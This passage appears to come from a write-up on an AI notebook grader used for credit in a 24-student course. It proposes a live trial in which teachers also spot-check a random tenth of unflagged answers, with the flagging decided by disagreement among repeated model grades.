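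In spring 2026, Hajizada and colleagues used their notebook grader on two homework assignments and two in-class tests that counted for credit in a course of 24 students. Instructors reviewed every score before releasing it, which protected the students but meant that the deployment did not test selective review.

Nobody seems to have published a live trial in which disagreement among repeated grades decided which answers a teacher saw. A course could run one safely by having teachers also grade a random tenth of the unflagged answers without seeing the model's grades. In the SURE study, this would have taken the first grader about 35 minutes with the first ensemble and given a direct estimate of how many errors went unflagged.
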